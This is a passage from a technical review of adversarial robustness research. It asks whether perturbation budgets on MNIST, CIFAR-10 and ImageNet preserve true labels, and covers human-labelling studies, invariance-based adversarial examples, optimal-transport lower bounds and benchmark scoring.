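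Distance between classes doesn't determine how robust a trained model will be, either. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes. After adversarial training, networks resisted attack on 91.3% of digits with blurred strokes, 94.6% of digits with reduced contrast, and 98.6% of pure black-and-white digits at reduced contrast. In a separate test, they rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network whose robust error was provably no more than 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of no more than 37.70%. Grey pixels evidently make a large difference, which is consistent with the 2014 argument about ink and blank paper.

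### The lowest error any classifier could have

The same distances can be used to calculate a minimum robust error for all classifiers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from the fact that an attacker can move two images to the same point if they are no more than 2ε apart. If the two have different labels, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong there. To count these unavoidable errors, the researchers match images from two classes, using each image at most once, and look for the largest possible number of pairs that are this close. If each class has n images and there are m such pairs, then

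$$\text{robust error}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{2n}$$

With 2,000 images in each class and 100 pairs, the error is at least 2.5%. Each image can appear in only one pair because a classifier can misclassify one image to get many others right. If an odd-looking 3 is close to fifty 7s, labeling that whole area "7" causes only one error. The calculation is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for matching two images whose balls meet and 1 for matching two whose balls don't. For two classes, some classifier achieves the bound exactly. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives similar bounds, also by matching.

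Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 3s and 7s from MNIST and to two classes from CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images of each. Under L-infinity, the MNIST bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the minimum error jumps to 50%. The CIFAR-10 bound stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, or 51/255.

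Yang and colleagues cite these bounds as further support, but the bounds aren't independent evidence. If all differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, there are no pairs to match, so the bound must be zero. A zero bound shows only that the recorded labels are compatible with one another at budget ε.

With more than two classes, counting overlapping pairs is no longer enough. Suppose a dataset has three equally common images, each from a different class. If every two of their balls overlap but no point lies in all three, a classifier can reach a worst-case accuracy of one half by choosing at random between the two possible labels in each overlap. If all three balls share a point, the best it can reach is one third. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, therefore listed every group of balls that share a point and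 found the best classifier by linear programming. Adversarially trained networks fell much further short of this optimum with many classes than with two.

In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) speed up the calculation by ignoring groups of many classes. Leaving groups out can only lower the bound, so it remains valid. They hope that such bounds will help people choose a budget without compute-intensive training runs. Using the bounds this way would rule out budgets at which the recorded labels conflict, but on CIFAR-10 it would not rule out 26/255, whatever the altered images looked like.

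*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a less favourable estimate. Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. The paper's upper limit on robust accuracy falls steadily as the ball grows, and it falls faster for CIFAR-10 than for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The bounds from recorded images allow perfect accuracy until two balls from different classes first meet. The two approaches can disagree because a finite dataset with one fixed label per image may not show that its classes overlap.

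### Duplicates, wrong labels and finer classes

A single mislabelled image can make the smallest distance between classes misleading. In SVHN, that distance was initially zero because one picture appeared twice among the 73,257 training images, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. Yang and colleagues removed three images from the training set, including another whose label of 1 was plainly wrong. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and the researchers excluded those along with two very noisy images.

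Removing so few images hardly affects an average score and is reasonable when the labels are mistakes. But the r-separation theorem applies only to the cleaned datasets. On the originals, no classifier can classify every image correctly, even with a budget of zero.

The margin is smaller for CIFAR-100, which divides images of the same size as CIFAR-10's into 100 finer classes. Park and colleagues report a smallest L-infinity distance of 0.067, or 17 grey levels, between its differently labelled training images. Half of that is 8.5/255, just above the standard budget of 8/255. The smallest distance may be zero, because the same paper reports a smallest L2 distance of zero, which is possible only if two identical images have different labels. Their L-infinity distance would also be zero, so the two figures can't describe the same set of images. If 0.067 is the distance after removing duplicates,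 CIFAR-100 passes the separation test by half a grey level.

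## Can a change within the budget turn one handwritten digit into another?

Tramèr and colleagues searched within a fixed perturbation budget around MNIST digits for images that people would read as a different digit, then asked people to label them. Within the common L-infinity budget of 0.3, a researcher working by hand turned about a quarter of a sample of test digits into other digits. Within a budget of 0.4, the share was 88%.

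### When the class changes but the prediction doesn't

Ordinary adversarial examples change a model's prediction without changing the true label, and invariance-based adversarial examples do the reverse. For example, someone might add strokes to a 3 until people read it as an 8, while the model still classifies it as a 3.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues described this kind of error in 2018, using invertible networks, which never map two different images to the same internal representation. They made large changes to what an image showed without changing the network's prediction. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued that training a model to resist ordinary attacks can make these errors more common. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label. No attack can change its predictions,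 but it is wrong whenever the true class changes.

Their less extreme example uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and still gets nearly every test point right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, so the classifier's answer stays the same and is now wrong. Ordinary attacks that keep a point on its own sphere always fail for points on the inner sphere, so testing with only those attacks would miss this error.

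Tramèr and colleagues added the condition that the change to the image must stay within the budget. Without this limit the task is trivial, because an attacker could replace an 8 with an image of a different digit that the model misreads as an 8.

### How the attack works

The attack doesn't use a model. It tries only to change what people see, so the same images, once people have labelled them, can test any number of classifiers. The L-infinity version has four steps:

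1. Pick a test digit and a target class that it could plausibly turn into. For a 1, the target was always a 7 or a 4.
2. Take the training digits of the target class and make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. Changes like these should leave a digit readable.
3. Find the copy closest to the test digit.
4. Move each pixel of the test digit towards the same pixel in that copy, by no more than the budget.

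With a budget of 0.3, a blank pixel that should become ink rises from 0 to 0.3, and an ink pixel that should disappear falls from 1 to 0.7. The new strokes are then pale grey and the unwanted old ones dark grey. With a budget of 0.4, the two greys are 0.4 and 0.6, which are much harder to tell apart.

The L0 version can change any pixel by any amount but is designed to change few of them. It marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the test digit and the closest copy, and groups them into clusters. Then it tests every combination of clusters, using an image generator to score how much each result looks like the target digit. In one case, turning an 8 into a 3 required only one of the three clusters. Selecting clusters this way halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

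One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half unmodified and half altered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so disagreement about the altered digits came from the alterations rather than careless labelling.

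| Change | Share of digits to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0 attack | 55% |
| L-infinity attack, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| L-infinity by hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| L-infinity attack, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| L-infinity by hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the people agreed on the new one. At least two of the published rates, 55% and 21%, probably follow a looser rule and include every digit whose most common label was new. For the L0 attack, they report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 with no agreement, which adds up to 107 although there were only 100 digits. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18 for what seems to be the same experiment, and it also sorts the digits by their most common label. At the 70% threshold, the 2019 rates are 48% and 14%.

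The stricter count leaves out digits whose label people no longer agreed on. In the 2019 results for a budget of 0.3, at least 70% of people still gave the original label to 74 of the 100 digits and a new label to 14. The other 12 had no agreed label, so the label-preservation assumption arguably fails for them too. If those 12 count, the automated attack broke the assumption for 26 digits.

All of these rates are minimums, because a better attempt may change digits that these attempts did not. At a budget of 0.4, the automated attack missed most of the changes a person could make by hand. At 0.3, the two methods gave similar results, which suggests most digits are hard to turn into another within that budget.

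The 88% also weakens the FGSM paper's argument about ink and blank paper, because people see the original greys, not a rounded copy. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that people can easily tell apart but that become identical after rounding. A classifier that rounds its input must give both the same label, even if it resists ordinary attacks well.

### How the models did

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the automated examples to which people had given a new label, and counted how often each classifier gave that new label. The classifiers included an undefended network, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD at 0.3, ABS and Binary-ABS. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS also rounds the pixels. The table shows each classifier's agreement with people alongside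 its standard robust accuracy, which uses the original labels.

| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD-trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |

The undefended network has the lowest robust accuracy, but its labels match people's most often. On the L0 examples, they matched 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the five robust models.

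The samples are small. At a budget of 0.3, people had changed the label of only 21 digits, so the 33% figure represents seven digits. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. The network in the 2019 paper classified none of the L-infinity examples correctly and only 54% of the L0 examples, slightly fewer than ABS.

Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training networks of one design with PGD, varying only the budget, from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the invariance-based examples, and even budgets below 0.1 made agreement worse than it was without adversarial training. The training also did harm at perturbation sizes too large for it to protect against. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against PGD at 0.3, but it was already worse than the undefended network on invariance-based examples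 of that size.

### The certified network

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines the layer-by-layer ranges described earlier with tighter bounds that follow how the output depends on the input. Their verified error at a budget of 0.4 was 12.06%, compared with 15.01% for the best earlier method. This means they proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the network gives the original label to every image in the box.

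Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

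A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, because people kept the original label for 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for every image in the box, including many whose true class had changed.

The hand-made digits also show that the 87% robust accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy at this budget. If 88% of test digits have an image of another class within 0.4, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a standard robust accuracy of at most 12%, so a classifier that reaches 87% must misread some altered digits.

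### Why no single radius works

Lowering the budget from 0.4 would remove many of these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius solves the problem. They call a distance d aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another:

$$O(x_1)=O(x),\;\;O(x_2)\neq O(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2)$$

The size of a change to an image in an Lp norm doesn't reliably indicate whether the true class has changed. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in L2 norm, the same amount as a random change that people can't see.

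Suppose the condition fails for an input x. The nearest input of another class, x₂, lies at distance ε*(x), and some member of x's own class, x₁, lies farther away. If a model is trained to be robust at a radius smaller than ε*(x), the training doesn't protect x₁, and the model may be too sensitive and misclassify it. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball of that radius around x contains x₂, and a model that keeps its prediction throughout the ball is too invariant and must misclassify x₂.

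In the two-pixel example from the first section, the cat at (0.40, 0.30) is 0.10 from the region of dogs and 0.30 from another possible cat image at (0.40, 0.60). A radius of 0.08 around the first cat excludes all the dogs, but it also excludes the second cat image. A radius of 0.30 includes that image, but it also includes some dogs, which the model would then have to label as cats.

The argument is stronger against large radii than against small ones. A model that is robust at x within a radius above ε*(x) must make an error somewhere within that radius. With a smaller radius, robustness doesn't rule out an error, but the model may still classify x₁ correctly for some other reason, as people do. The argument therefore proves that robustness in a norm ball can't guarantee correct answers, but not that every classifier must be too sensitive or too invariant.

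That radius differs between examples. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which makes it hard to set one budget for the whole dataset. Replacing the norm with an aligned distance is also difficult, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

### Why such a model still scores well

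The certified network got at least 87% of the ordinary test digits right, even though it misread so many of the altered ones. This is partly because the dataset contains few or no examples that would expose the error. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits.

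That explains how a network can fit its training data, but not how it can also do well on new digits. It needs what they call overly robust features to do that, which predict the label within the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the true class. One possible example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST this count is a fairly good clue to an 8, because an 8 uses a lot of ink, though people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Most pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 hardly affects the count.

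They also built a small mathematical model of the effect, with two classes, +1 and −1. The true class is the sign of a number x₁, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class across all possible inputs. In the dataset, however, x₂ nearly always matches the class, because the people who assembled the data left out unusual inputs.

Suppose x₂ matches the class in 99% of the recorded examples, and the budget is 0.99. A classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 99%, because flipping the sign of x₂ takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ always gives the true class, but its robust accuracy is zero. An attacker can lower x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the true class from +1 to −1. The evaluator still uses the original label, so it records an error when the x₁ classifier correctly changes its answer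 to −1. It counts the x₂ classifier as robust for keeping the answer +1, even though that answer is now wrong.

The inputs in this model also include many other numbers that each weakly predict the class. A classifier trained in the ordinary way adds up this weak evidence, so a small change to all of these numbers can flip its prediction. The same dataset can therefore produce models that are too sensitive or too invariant, depending on the training method.

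If uniform data are the cause, more varied data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who rotated and shifted each digit before adding an L-infinity perturbation. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, as one would expect if some of the labels inside the ball were wrong. The networks also agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts. At large budgets they still did worse than the undefended network, so this variety helped only partly. The experiment doesn't show which features the real networks had learned.

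### How much the digit study can prove

The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten and thirteen times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist changes that large. This was possible because MNIST's pixels are nearly binary. Photographs lack this property, and a change of 0.3 would obscure most of their detail, so the human results can't be scaled down to estimate what happens at 8/255. The results also don't cover smaller MNIST budgets, so they don't show whether the original FGSM budget of 0.25 preserves labels.

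An author who knew the study's aim made the most successful examples. This matters less than it might seem, because other people judged the results and the label-preservation assumption covers every image in the ball, including those that only a skilled editor would find. A successful automated attack on a model also counts, however clever its method.

The small number of judges is a more serious weakness. Forty people each labelled 50 altered digits, for a total of 2,000 judgments. If they covered all the sets in the table, fewer than six people on average saw each altered digit. One person's answer could then decide whether a digit passed the 70% threshold, so the smaller differences, such as 21% against 26%, mean little. The rise to 88% is far too large to explain this way.

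### Training on both kinds of example

If false labels inside the ball cause the problem, correct labels might fix it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 examples with the automated attack and asked ten people to label them, taking the most common answer as the true label. They tested the trained networks on 100 PGD examples with a budget of 0.3 and on the 100 hand-made digits published by Tramèr and colleagues.

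| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance-based examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

PGD training again reduced agreement with people, this time by 22 points. The ordinary network's 80% is higher than in the earlier study because Rauter and colleagues tested on all the hand-made digits, including those people still read as the original digit.

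Training on both kinds of example was a compromise that beat PGD training and ordinary training only if invariance-based examples made up between 43% and 90% of all attacks. The scores varied widely during training and at one point reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the hand-made digits, so a more stable method might do better. The human labels were essential, because using labels from the attack algorithm instead reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%.

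Rauter and colleagues partially replicated the original study. They trained new networks and saw the same effect, but they tested them on the original images and labels, so their results don't independently confirm how often people change their answer.

### The same effect in graphs and text

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, partly by their connections. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of connections. The researchers generated the graphs from a known formula, so they could calculate the most likely class of any node after any change instead of relying on human labellers.

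In one setting, changing three connections could change the true class of 47% of the nodes. When the budget was two more than the number of connections a node already had, the figure was 99.4%. All the graph networks tested kept their original predictions past the point where the true class changed. For one common type, 30.3% of the measured robustness lay beyond that point under a weak attack in one setting, and 11.4% under a strong attack. Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order with or without a correction for this, so the error inflated the scores more than it distorted the comparison. These results come from artificial graphs, but they are more exact than any human study can be, and they show that the effect isn't limited to digits.

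*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) compares two kinds of word substitution in text. Replacing words with synonyms should preserve the correct answer, while replacing one word with its opposite should often change it. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. When an attacker changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of two matching questions about analog and digital systems, the language model BERT still classified them as duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

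On a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training BERT to withstand synonym attacks cut their success rate from 36% to 11% but raised the success rate of attacks with opposites from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the success rate of attacks with opposites rose from 56% to 67%. Chen and colleagues then trained the models to keep a sentence's internal representation close to that of its synonym version and far from that of its opposite version. After this training, attacks on BERT succeeded about 26% of the time with synonyms and 34% with opposites, both lower than after ordinary training.

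This is weaker evidence about what a perturbation ball contains, because the substitutions allowed in training didn't include opposites. The models therefore learned too much invariance without being given false labels. The researchers also assumed that substituting an opposite changes the correct answer, which they acknowledge isn't always true.

### Excessive invariance in photographs

Photograph classifiers make similar errors, though the known examples involve changes far larger than the standard budgets. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would have affected the network's loss, and added a small correction to keep its confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier,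 but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

The method worked on both an ordinary ImageNet network and an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of excessive invariance. Some evidence even suggests that adversarial training reduces it. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work in which robust networks were less likely than ordinary ones to give nearly identical internal scores to images of different classes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also links robust accuracy to lower-dimensional class sets. Both findings concern the whole space of images, so adversarial training could still increase excessive invariance inside the ball, where it directly trains the model to keep the same answer.

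In the most recent comparison with people, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under PGD and agreement with human labels across 17 robust ImageNet models. If training at 4/255 made photograph classifiers as invariant as training at 0.3 makes digit classifiers, we might expect the more robust models to agree with people less. But the test images lay outside the perturbation balls, so the result is only weak evidence about the labels inside them.

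## Does the true class change at the standard budget for photographs?

At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, an attack can change what some photographs show. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their most robust network and examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. That is about 7% of the test set, a much smaller share than for handwritten digits at 0.3 or 0.4, but enough to affect the scores of the best networks.

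### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The study began with a question about training. Ordinary networks classify nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the best robust accuracy at the time was about 71%. To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of their formulas is

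$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is a test loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the first two terms are about 0.06 and 0.14, so the loss is about 0.68. Doubling N or D shrinks its term by only about 15%, and no amount of either can bring the loss below 0.48.

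A second fit converts this loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.68 gives an accuracy of roughly 75%, and a loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

This ceiling is a long extrapolation, since their best network was still about 15 points below it. Another of their formulas, which treats image quality differently, has a minimum loss of 0.52, which converts to a ceiling of about 87%. The ceiling could also reflect the limits of this type of network or training method rather than anything about the labels, so the researchers tested people.

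### What people saw in the attacked images

Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images on a web page, at their own pace. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean version. They classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, compared with 44.12% for GPT-4.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right:

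$$\frac{7371+0.637\times 2629}{10000}=\frac{7371+1675}{10000}=90.46\%$$

The researchers note that the human figure is close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The human figure comes from images that fooled a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, whereas a network near the ceiling would face attacks designed to fool it. The researchers also acknowledge that people might do worse if an attacker could target them directly.

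Raters sometimes pick the right class by luck, so Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. If four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would be right 34% of the time, but at least two would be right only 5% of the time. Accepting any single correct answer would therefore have counted many unrecognisable images as valid.

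The rule is lenient when people disagree. A cat photograph still counts as valid if one person confidently sees a cat and the other two confidently see a dog. The average person misread about 954 of the attacked images, while the rule rejects 727. This is why the paper reports that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, although its own validity rule gives 7.3%.

For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In these "deceptive" images, the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog. They are evidence against the no-other-class claim. The "ambiguous" images, in which the object was warped or hard to make out, contradict only the stricter claim that every image in the ball stays recognisable.

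Dropping the invalid images raises the network's score:

$$\frac{7371}{10000-727}=79.49\%$$

Removing the invalid images makes a perfect score look more attainable, but the estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is still about 17 points behind people.

The corrected score is also uncertain, because AutoAttack returns only one image from each ball. Another image in the same ball might fool the network while still clearly showing the labelled object. If all 727 balls contain such an image, the original score of 73.71% is correct. If none does, the network should get credit for all 727, which would raise its score to 80.98%.

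### How reliable is the count?

Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative group of raters. They knew the images had been attacked, and the web page kept a running score of how often they agreed with the original labels and with the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged the small number of raters and put some of the images in a public quiz so that others could check their estimates. Still, one careless rater could not make an image count as invalid, because at least two of the three had to misread it and the third had to misread it or be unsure.

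A more serious problem is that CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people misread some of them before any attack. The images in this study were harder than average. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 without an attack.

People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If the drop is 25 percentage points, they classified about 89% of the clean images correctly; if it is relative, about 85%. The average person would then have misclassified 300 to 400 images before the attack and another 560 to 660 because of it. The attack therefore accounts for errors on about 6% of the whole test set, and the rest of the 9.5% comes from photographs that were already hard to classify. Some of the 727 invalid images were probably also hard to classify before the attack.

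The count could also be too low. Nobody looked for class changes in the other 7,371 balls, where AutoAttack had failed to fool the network. A search for perturbations that change how people classify the image might find more class changes, as it did with handwritten digits.

Even with these uncertainties, rater mistakes probably don't explain every deceptive image. The label-preservation assumption is very probably false at 8/255 for at least a few percent of CIFAR-10 test images. But the raters could still recognise the original object in most of the images that fooled the network, so most of the network's errors were real.

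### Why the attacked network matters

The 727 images came from attacks on one exceptionally robust network. An attack on an ordinary network at the same budget would usually leave the object easy to recognise. Ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker can cause an error by changing those patterns alone. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these patterns, so an attack often has to change outlines, textures and colours that people also rely on.

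Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by showing people altered ImageNet photographs of animals, each 224 by 224 pixels. They produced the alterations by attacking either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one of the same design. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The study concentrated on L2 budgets of up to 30, while the distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

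At a budget of 30, changes generated with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. Changes of the same size generated with a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. So many images within this budget are ones that people assign to another class, but they are hard to find without a suitable network to guide the search.

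*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models of the human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its analyses used changes too small for people to notice, so it supports the explanation but provides no evidence about labels.

Perturbations made to fool ordinary networks can also mislead people who have very little time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once with a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10. They also added a layer that blurred the images to imitate the human eye. People saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean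 ones. They also made more mistakes than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so visual noise alone can't explain the effect.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. If the true class is the one that careful labellers agree on, they were right, and their experiment is not evidence against label preservation.

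Haste is less likely to explain the other results. Bartoldson and colleagues set no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, although even 800 milliseconds is short for careful labelling.

A robust network is still a poor substitute for human judges. Reznik and colleagues showed ten viewers each picture designed to confuse robust networks. Even when all ten agreed on a label, the networks that the picture targeted chose the same label only about half the time. Attacking a robust network can help researchers find images whose true class may have changed, but people have to confirm the change.

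The label-preservation assumption applies to every image within the perturbation budget, but a benchmark score depends only on the images that fool the network being tested. False labels therefore have the largest effect on the scores of the most robust networks.

### Other budgets and resolutions

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed how much the search method matters. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. The budget came from the original FGSM paper, where it applied to preprocessed data on a different scale, so it is about three times the modern standard.

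They ran two versions of PGD. After each step, one version made the picture more similar to the original on SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look to people, and the other made it less similar. People correctly classified 91% of the clean pictures, 79% of the pictures from the first version and 36% from the second. Their average confidence on the second version's pictures was only 3.04 out of 5, so many of those pictures were probably unclear rather than convincing examples of another class. In a second experiment, with an L2 budget of 6, twelve times the usual one, the corresponding figures were 93%, 89% and 57%.

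| Photographs | Budget | Network attacked | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Very robust | About 64% correct, on the images that fooled the network |
| CIFAR-10 | About 25/255 | Robust | 79% or 36% correct, depending on the search |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 6 | Robust | 89% or 57% correct, depending on the search |
| ImageNet | L2 of 30 | Ordinary | Almost none |
| ImageNet | L2 of 30 | Robust | About 90% no longer chose the original category |
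| ImageNet | 32/255 | Ten ordinary networks | More mistakes at about 70 milliseconds, but generally none with unlimited time |

None of the ImageNet results establishes whether the true class changes at the standard budget of 4/255. An L2 distance of 30, spread evenly over a photograph of this size, changes each value by about 20 grey levels. The standard budget allows an L2 distance of at most 6.1, about a fifth as much. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that looks more like a dog after a change of 8/255, but they chose it because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog. Such examples probably exist at 4/255 too, since some photographs are close to the edge of their class, but these studies didn't measure how common they are.

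Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs at the same resolution, some clean and some attacked at the standard sizes, and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but they spotted most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of those of 8/255. Changes within the standard budgets are therefore often visible in photographs of this size, at least to people who know what to look for. These figures don't show how often the true class changes, because a viewer can notice odd texture on a sparrow and still recognise it as a sparrow.

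### Recent evidence and current benchmarks

Another dataset provides some informal support for the CIFAR-10 result. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) defended a method that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several image resolutions. Another team had reported reducing the method's accuracy to nearly zero, but a coding error had let its changes to the images build up from round to round, reaching as much as 160/255. When Fort kept the attack within 8/255, the method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%.

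Some of the attacks that still succeeded also changed what people saw. Fort showed two of the attacked pictures to a lecture audience and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the picture of a house a road and the picture of the sea a mountain, as the model had. This is weak evidence, since Fort chose the two pictures, restricted the answers and reported no vote counts. But it suggests that the class changes Bartoldson and colleagues saw are not limited to their network or to CIFAR-10.

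None of the human studies from 2025 and 2026 repeats the CIFAR-10 test with a larger group of independent raters, so the estimate for the most widely used photograph benchmark still depends on three people and an AI model from 2023.

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing from the benchmark any test image that AutoAttack can make invalid. RobustBench has not adopted this filter. In April 2026 it still listed their network at 73.71%, the score that counts all 727 invalid images as errors. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which Fort co-wrote in 2026, also scores networks by the original labels at 8/255. It says that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This is usually true of ordinary networks, but it conflicts with Fort's examples from a year earlier.

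A fixed list of excluded images would be easy to apply but unfair. The 727 images became invalid in an attack on one network. An attack on a weaker network would often leave the same photographs recognisable, so excluding them would hide that network's real mistakes. A fair filter would need people to check the attacked images separately for each network, which would remove much of the convenience of an automatic benchmark.

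## What goes wrong when a ball crosses a class boundary?

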